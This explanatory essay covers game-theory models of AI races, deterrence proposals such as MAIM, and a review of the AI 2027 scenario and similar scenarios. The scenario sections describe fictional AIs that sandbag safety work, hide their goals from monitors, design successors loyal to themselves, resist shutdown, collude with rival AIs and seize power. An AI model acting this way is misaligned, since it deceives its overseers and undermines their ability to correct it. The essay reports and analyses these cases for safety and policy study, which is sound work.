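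Most of the forecasts Todd scored are relevant to the first number. They cover mathematics, programming and the length of tasks AI can finish, which are all parts of AI research, so there is a good case for expecting automation earlier than the same forecasters once did. How much progress would then speed up further progress depends on the returns to research and on compute, and nobody scored forecasts of those.

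The forecasting record offers some evidence on the second number. Todd admits he put too little weight on further acceleration, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so some of what surprised forecasters in 2026 may have been an early effect of the loop itself. In the spring, Todd thought AI was making research only about 1.2 times faster, and that chance or an unusually large training run better explained the jump with Mythos. METR's later figures imply a multiplier of about 1.7. The higher figure is a better reason to raise the second number than a list of benchmarks beaten earlier than expected, though the loop could still fade.

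Superforecasters did worst on the speed of AI progress, but they have so far been right that the economy would change little in the short run. In the METR pilot, they gave very low odds to extreme events, which assumes that the world will keep absorbing AI slowly even if progress triples. No forecast that has come due has tested that assumption.

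## Game theory and strategic arguments about racing

In METR's pilot, superforecasters expected human intervention to prevent the worst consequences of very fast AI progress. But whether a lab or a state slows down depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory studies such choices with simplified models in which each player picks the best response to the others' choices. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice, though the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

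### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

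A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know it. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can win only by setting its own just below s − 0.3, so winning is worth about s − 0.3. Coming second is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal at s = 0.3/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to challenge. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

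With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%, and the payoffs are 0.6 for the leader and 0.3 for the follower. Both would do better if the leader took every precaution and the follower accepted second place, because the payoffs would then be 1 and 0.5. But the follower could do better still by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7 and winning.

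Armstrong and colleagues' formulas average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The chances of disaster below are for capabilities between 0 and 2. Capability matters a lot in this range because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
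| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. If five teams are racing and nobody knows who is ahead, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. When everyone knows who is ahead, adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two.

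Knowing their own strength and how close their rivals are raises the risk because teams can judge when a gamble might be worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can see that it has little chance of winning safely, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect from falling behind.

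In some cases, openness between rivals lowers the risk even in this model. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the two-team risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both know everything.

### Watching a rival slow down

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once. In a longer race, a firm can see a rival stop and respond by stopping too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that keep developing a technology until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, but every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

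If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, both stop in time to avoid the worst of the risk, because a firm that stops at the right moment knows its rival will see this and no longer have a reason to continue. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. With little trust, both firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

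*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of it. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as racing firms do. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers each firm's annual profit growth by ten percentage points. Both would accept the slower growth if racing carried the equivalent of a steady disaster risk above 10% a year.

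Both firms prefer this arrangement, but it isn't guaranteed, because one might gain by breaking away. The firms race when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high enough. In between, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety research is almost as fast as racing.

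Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds if its internal models become visible only at release. Such a delay already exists at Anthropic, which had not released some of the models METR examined.

### What a lead is worth

Self-improvement raises the stakes because it can turn a short lead into a large technological gap. At a progress multiplier of ten, a leader three months ahead makes 30 months of ordinary progress before its rival reaches the point where the speedup began. If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, it can cover those 30 months in three, so the lead in calendar time is still three months even though the technological gap has grown. At a multiplier of 1.7, the figure implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic, the same lead would amount to only about five months of ordinary progress.

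The leader could stop for up to three months to work on safety without losing first place. If AI also made safety research ten times faster, the pause would yield 30 months' worth of work. But some of the work may depend on human judgment or on watching how a system behaves over time. If half of the work still went at the old speed, safety research would be only about 1.8 times faster overall, and the pause would yield about five and a half months' worth. The leader has much more room for safety only if AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up other AI research.

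Faster progress also gives the rival more reason to steal or attack. A thief who copied the leader's weights after three months would gain 30 months of ordinary progress at once. An attack that halted the leader for three months would let the rival catch up. The rival would also have reason to act before the leader turned its technology into military power. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage," and a rival government that believed this would be under strong pressure to act quickly.

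### Winning first and spending the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to reach superintelligence first. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he expected a healthy lead to let the country "cash in" part of it for extra work on safety. The argument has four premises:

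1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. If the United States held back, an authoritarian rival might get there first.
3. Competing hard would produce a lead long enough to spend on safety.
4. The United States would actually spend it that way.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, since a longer lead makes the winner safer. But teams in the model get their leads by chance. In a real race, American efforts to pull ahead might make China speed up, steal or attack, and any of these could shorten the lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. Premise 4 is also doubtful, because it requires a government that has raced for dominance to give up some of what it has just won.

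Supporters of racing can reply that holding back is dangerous too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing, but in *The Manhattan Trap* they illustrate this reply with numbers. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build one. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, holding back would be safer.

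### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the case for racing but argue that those premises refute its conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that states understand this, and that states care most about their own survival. They identify three dangers of racing under these assumptions.

The first danger is war. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten the rival's existence, so the rival might attack before the system was finished. It would hold off only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race. If it did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. A project that needs enormous data centers would be hard to hide. And if the rival expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time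 for safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could no longer steal the technology would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman note that in one war game, states that were falling behind regularly attacked.

The next danger is losing control of the AI. A system powerful enough to defeat any military would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. It would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved very rapidly, since slow progress would give other states time to catch up or interfere. But rapid improvement would also leave the least time to develop ways to control it.

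Even if the United States won the race and kept its superintelligence under control, the technology could concentrate power at home. Whoever ran it would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as the country had over its rivals, so the United States might lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs to one state:

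| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could be enough.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) challenges Katzke and Futerman's choice of payoffs. Its model treats a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state then gains by racing even if the other holds back, which makes the contest a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the table, the 2 would become a number above 10. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a state which cares about survival cannot ignore a disaster that destroys both sides. The disagreement is therefore about whether leaders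 fear that distant disaster as much as they fear immediate defeat.

The zero in the table is also disputable, because it makes being left behind only slightly worse than a race. If a government valued being left behind at −20, it would need to be at least 72% confident that its rival was holding back before holding back itself, so inspections would have to be far more reliable.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that either description could be right, depending on what states believe. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If they fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, both race, especially when they are nearly level. States between these two cases face a trust dilemma. The leading state might also pause while a desperate laggard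 keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint pause is becoming more plausible because concern about AI is rising. But much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which may be a poor guide to what political leaders would do in a crisis.

Inspection is another weak point. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence projects to stand out because they need huge new data centers, so inspectors would need to see little else. But a software intelligence explosion could run in existing data centers. Inspectors would then have to know what the chips were computing, and a state might refuse to show them because this would reveal military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder.

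### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without much trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to disable any rival project that could give its owner dominance. They would escalate from covert sabotage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centers. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM states would act before the dangerous system was finished.

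Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case of an American lead and a Chinese threat, and breaks the argument into three premises, each with a rough probability:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
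| If both hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the deterrence argument correctly describes what will happen. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show that the argument can be likely to fail even if each step is plausible.

The best reason to doubt that China would expect to lose its power is that nuclear weapons might survive even a superintelligent opponent. Command systems can be kept off computer networks, and a few dozen surviving warheads might be enough to deter an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney make the related objection that the two countries' AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn those months into a huge gap. The lead could grow that much if automation speeds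 up research a lot and the speed-up lasts, which depends on the returns to research.

China might also hesitate to sabotage American AI because it feared escalation or could not tell when the danger had become serious enough. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. They argue that deterrence can work even without a precise line, as it has with threats to retaliate for a severe cyberattack on American infrastructure. But AI research is becoming automated gradually, and even Anthropic's ratings of its own automation are uncertain. A foreign government would have to judge from outside how much of its research a lab had automated, and decide whether stopping it was worth a conflict.

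In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis describes deterrence as depending on a level of progress that rivals can detect and stop in time, and worries that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks of research being fully automated. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. That would leave time for sabotage, though perhaps not for much negotiation beforehand.

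A more basic problem is that the United States may have no reason to back down. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state which halts its program loses as much as one whose program is destroyed, so it might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still slow the state down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and would encourage it to choose less alarming methods. That would achieve less than stopping superintelligence altogether.

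Protecting AI projects can also make deterrence less stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that a stable balance requires each side to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if data centers became immune to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to strengthen their defenses in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But weak security that leaves projects open to sabotage also makes model weights easier to steal.

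### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race for superintelligence would carry three risks: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. Winning the race would remove only the first risk.

Their argument rests on weaker assumptions than "The Manhattan Trap" does. They doubt that leaders fully understand superintelligence, and think many would dismiss it as science fiction. If they are right, a deliberate preventive war is less likely, but leaders are also less likely to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. War could still start in other ways. AI might leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and because AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile arsenals, both sides might expect to win. A race would also add to tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced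 chips.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that the race is not yet inevitable, because China does not appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. The main difficulty is that this appearance may be misleading, since software progress is easy to hide, and China could start racing later, after the United States had given up part of its lead. They reply that loud American talk of a race is itself likely to push China into one.

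They also favor measures that would help even if China did race. No state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods of keeping AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This precedent fits best when a safety method barely slows development. Otherwise, a state that is behind has the same incentive to drop the method as the weaker teams in the 2013 model.

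### Actors, payoffs and finish lines

All these arguments simplify who makes the decisions. Delaney treats the United States and China as single actors, but acknowledges that private companies make many of the important choices in America. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and leaves companies out, though it notes that they may be part of the real race. A president might want to slow down while a lab's investors wanted to speed up, or the reverse. A government's promise is also less credible if the government cannot control its companies.

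The payoffs are uncertain too. Changing one number in Katzke and Futerman's table raised the confidence a state would need from 11% to 72%, and nobody can measure how much a government would fear being left behind. Armstrong and colleagues assume that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues write that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear officials might come close to that preference and accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

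Many of the arguments also rely on a recognizable finish line. In the 2013 model, the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Delaney thinks that reaching superintelligence a week early would not bring supremacy, which depends on the size of the gap in capability. Without a clear finish line, a leader cannot tell when its lead is large enough to stop and work on safety, and a rival cannot tell how long it can safely wait before attacking.

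Fudenberg and Koh's models have no finish line, but the firms in them know how quickly the danger grows as AI advances. Real decision-makers don't know this, and even the forecasters in METR's pilot disagreed widely about how likely extreme events were.

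## AI 2027 and other written scenarios

Unlike a game theorist, who fixes the players' options and payoffs in advance, a scenario writer has to decide what particular people would know in a given month and what they would do about it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) did this for an intelligence explosion at OpenBrain, a fictional American lab. Their story runs from mid-2025 to October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against the company. They wrote two endings, one for each result of the vote.

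### How the authors built it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a shorter scenario in 2021. He got many things wrong but anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. For AI 2027, he worked with three other researchers, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The group wrote the first period, worked out what would come next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that version and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people.

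Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. In 2027 AI begins to speed up AI research enough to bend those trends, so the authors needed another method. They set four milestones:

- AI that can do the work of the best programmer in AI research, faster and more cheaply (March 2027)
- AI that can do the same for all the mental work in AI research (August 2027)
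- AI that is vastly better at AI research than the best human (November 2027)
- AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task (December 2027)

For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long people alone would need and then how much AI would shorten that time. It says the whole sequence could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

AI 2027's title gives the year its writers thought was the single most likely for AI at this level. Their median dates were later because they also saw some chance that it would take much longer. Eli Lifland's median for the first milestone was 2030.

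### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with AI research, and each new model speeds up work on the next:

| Date in the story | Newest AI | Progress multiplier | Research at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI codes quickly but needs careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Every researcher manages a team of AI agents |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | AI does all the coding |
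| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Most of the staff can no longer contribute |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 | AI dominates the research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Each copy is a better AI researcher than any human |

These multipliers cover only algorithms, which AI 2027 counts as about half of AI progress. Compute keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of ten makes overall progress about five times faster. If each multiplier lasts until the next one in the table, OpenBrain makes about nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress from January through September 2027, including more than four years' worth in September alone.

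AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027, Agent-3 gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, but research goes only four times faster. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think 50 times as fast as people, but a shortage of compute for experiments limits the research speedup to 50 times.

In AI 2027, China's leaders begin to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 and move chips to one protected site. Their spies could steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company would then tighten its security, so the leaders must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. They wait, and in February 2027 China steals Agent-2 in under two hours using an insider's credentials. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading lab, but they do little damage because the lab has cut its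 systems off from the outside.

In AI 2027, stolen model weights don't make up for DeepCent's shortage of chips. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute, and by August AI makes its research progress 10 times faster, compared with 25 times faster at OpenBrain. DeepCent is two months behind and expects to fall further behind.

The American government gets involved gradually. After the theft, it adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. In May it requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. By August, the White House has contingency plans to hand rival companies' data centers to OpenBrain and has asked for a plan to attack Chinese ones. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue.

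By then the AI has become hard to supervise. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but the company can check honesty only where answers are clearly right or wrong. Agent-3 learns to produce work that looks good. Agent-4 develops goals of its own, chiefly to keep doing research and gain influence, and hides them. Since March, OpenBrain's models have also passed along their reasoning as long lists of numbers instead of English, which is more efficient but unreadable to people. AI 2027 treats this step as uncertain and suggests that the story would be much more hopeful if models reasoned honestly in English.

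### The committee's vote

In September, Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, as if Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. Neither finding is proof, and the probes are prone to false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

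In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to manage the project. Worried researchers tell the committee that continuing to trust Agent-4 carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive, pretending to be neutral, suggests more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

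In AI 2027, rivalry with China raises the amount of evidence the safety team needs to justify a pause. A serious chance of danger might be enough if there were no close rival. But the Chinese lab DeepCent is two months behind, so the team has to show a danger worse than losing to China, and it can't get that evidence without the pause it is asking for. The chief executive's compromise also lets hesitant committee members vote for speed without appearing to ignore the warning.

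The committee may be wrong about the treaty. China had sounded out American diplomats about arms control in August, without success, and joined the calls for a pause in October. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, this could be a trust dilemma that the Americans are treating as a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both sides would rather stop, the practical problem is how each could check that the other had stopped, which the committee doesn't discuss.

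In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down, so only two members need to change sides. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but both are also present in the race ending. The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way to get from the same vote to a future in which people stay in control.

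### The race ending

OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave Agent-4's goals unchanged. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and the company starts using it in November. Agent-5 gains influence through office politics and lobbying. AI 2027 argues that the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist, because many powerful people already want to believe it is safe.

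DeepCent is now three months behind. In November, China's leader, alarmed by Chinese researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers major concessions in return for a pause. The American president refuses because the United States is winning and its lead seems too valuable to give up. A month earlier, the lead had seemed too short to allow a pause.

In 2028, each country's AI persuades its military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries give their AIs more control. The two AIs then negotiate a peace treaty, to be enforced by a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. It serves the AIs that designed it, though people believe it will serve both nations. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

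### The slowdown ending

In *AI 2027*, if the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their lies, so they contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how AI models function internally and was hiding this so that it could pass its own goals on to its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

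The replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can read its plans. It makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. OpenBrain therefore gives up about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress each month it uses Safer-1, and by December it has lost its lead.

OpenBrain recovers for two reasons. The president uses emergency powers to make five trailing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. By January, only three months after the vote, hundreds of researchers working with Safer-1 have also found a training method that gives its successor the intended goals. If either effort had failed, the decision to slow down could have ended in defeat or in another misaligned AI.

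The race continues. In December the two governments consider a pause and a joint project, but they do nothing because neither wants to be seen giving in. In February the president decides to seek outright victory. In April, when OpenBrain is about to build superintelligence, some of the safety team beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. It overrides the same worry for the same reason in the race ending, but in this ending the AI is aligned.

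China's AI is misaligned. In July it secretly offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space, and the American AI accepts. A public peace treaty hides the deal from China. People survive and grow rich, but a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI.

### Scenarios with different assumptions

In early 2026 a researcher working with the AI Futures Project team published a scenario that changes two main assumptions of AI 2027. In it, OpenBrain leads two American rivals by only a month, and Agent-4 fights back when it expects to be shut down.

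Closer competition pushes the companies to release products early, and an AI's change to hospital software kills four patients. But one of the rivals keeps its model's reasoning readable for longer and ends up with an aligned AI. Competition therefore gives the government an alternative, and the president can order OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 while the country still has a comparable AI.

The shutdown comes too late, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese spies steal its weights. It forms an alliance with China's AI, publishes its weights, and offers to help governments that fear American dominance, more than a dozen of which begin to use it. After an Iranian drone attack on a data center, the leading AIs agree to divide up outer space, with a quarter going to the aligned AI and the people it serves. To enforce the public part of the deal, countries switch off about 90% of the world's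 AI compute until they have made enough chips that can run only an approved AI.

The author changed both assumptions at once, along with smaller ones such as a more competent American government, so it is hard to tell which change caused which result. The story still ends much like the slowdown ending, with a treaty and an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce it. The author tried two other endings but ran into problems with both, and couldn't tell whether the resemblance reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

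In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), the United States and China intervene early, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is subtitled "Plan A" because the group recommends it rather than predicts it. Under the two countries' "verified slowdown," companies in several countries keep building better AI, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe the agreement as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, which leaves time to solve alignment and spread power more widely.

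*AI 2027* had already sketched how the two countries could check on each other by registering their advanced chips and fitting them with tamper-resistant devices that report how they are used. Each side would assume that the other had hidden some chips. Even so, if research depends heavily on compute, a secret cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast, and would struggle to compete with the large monitored data centers. But the more likely a software intelligence explosion is, the more dangerous a small hidden cluster would be.

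The group calls its method "scenario scrutiny," which Lawfare describes as testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work in practice. Writing out every step can reveal a gap in a plan, but the authors still choose how each government reacts. In the slowdown ending, they had the same two governments fail to agree, mainly for political reasons. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the plan a wish list. Semafor reports that people who favor faster AI development have dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that the group is not against growth, but that people can enjoy its benefits only if they avoid the risks.

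### Objections and replies

One objection to *AI 2027* is that its dates rest on a fragile model. The original forecast relied on METR's time horizon and on assumptions about how quickly it would grow. The authors have corrected this work several times. In July 2025, their changes pushed back the median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. In December, they replaced a graph because its curve did not come from their model. METR's criticism showed that changing one parameter could shift the forecast of even the authors' later model by two decades.

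*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. It adds a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Call that speed-up U. The authors assume that U − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that U is now 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that U will be about 20 when AI can replace human programmers. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. With other starting values, the wait changes as follows:

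| Present speed-up | Basis | Months until AI can replace programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low estimate from METR's trial | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's central estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |

A range of about two and a half years is much narrower than two decades. The doubling time is also uncertain, because it comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and METR's first trial showed how badly people can judge their own speed. The authors reply that a constant bias would have little effect on the growth rate. That seems right as long as staff have not become more enthusiastic as the models have improved.

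FutureSearch, a forecasting group that worked with the authors' models before publication, raised broader doubts. Its forecasters expected superhuman programmers to arrive later because of research bottlenecks, the labs' commercial incentives and government intervention. The authors moved toward that view during 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back toward their original one in early 2026. In a retrospective, FutureSearch admits that the scenario had seemed far-fetched but says that many of its specific predictions now look close to reality.

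Another objection is that a long chain of uncertain events is unlikely even if each event is plausible. If a story needs ten events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agrees that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says that working through a specific story is useful even if that story is unlikely.

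That reply works better for some parts of the story than for others. A lab could face the committee's dilemma in a different year, or with a rival that had never stolen anything. But it would face the dilemma only if its models' reasoning were unreadable or dishonest, misaligned AI were hard to detect, and a rival were close. The probability of those conditions matters much more than that of the exact plot.

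AI 2027 describes China in little detail. It follows the arguments inside OpenBrain closely, but the Chinese side is mostly a single leader, some hawks and doves, and a lab that copies or chases the Americans. In the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders adopt a poor safety method out of wishful thinking, with little indication of who might have objected. This makes the scenario less useful as a guide to treaties, because the outcome depends on what Chinese leaders believe and would accept. In their mid-2026 review, the authors wrote that they were not China experts and counted the section on China's awakening as more of a miss.

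*AI 2027* might also encourage the race it warns about. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. An official could conclude from the slowdown ending that caution makes the United States lose its lead, and that the country should respond by concentrating compute in one company and trying to win. The authors wrote that neither ending is a recommendation, though they think the committee should vote to slow down. The race ending supports that view, because the United States beats China but loses everything to its own AI. Still, *AI 2027* offered no plan, and the group did not publish one until more than a year later.

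### How the scenario compares with events

Only the part up to the end of 2026 can be graded so far, and the authors considered it much better grounded than the rest. They have checked their 2025 predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and later ones in the mid-2026 review:

| Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|
| The best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
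| The leading lab has $18 billion in annualized revenue in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading lab is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Other labs are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | The top American labs were 0 to 2 months apart |
| China's best lab is about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months behind on Epoch AI's index |
| China begins to centralize AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
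| OpenBrain can keep out organized criminals and rogue insiders by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably keep out AI agents |

AI 2027 correctly predicted that AI would take over much of the coding at the labs in early 2026. It was wrong about how far apart the labs would be, which affects the story's central choice. If OpenBrain had a domestic rival a month behind, a pause would give that company the lead before DeepCent could catch up. The committee could then protect America's lead only by slowing the other American labs too, or by relying on one of them, as the president does in the scenario with competing AIs.

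Outsiders also know more than AI 2027 suggested they would. In the scenario, the public learns about Agent-4 only through a leak, but METR published its main conclusions about Anthropic's unreleased models with the company's consent.

In early 2026 the authors estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By mid-2026 their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace human programmers in mid-2027.

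In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

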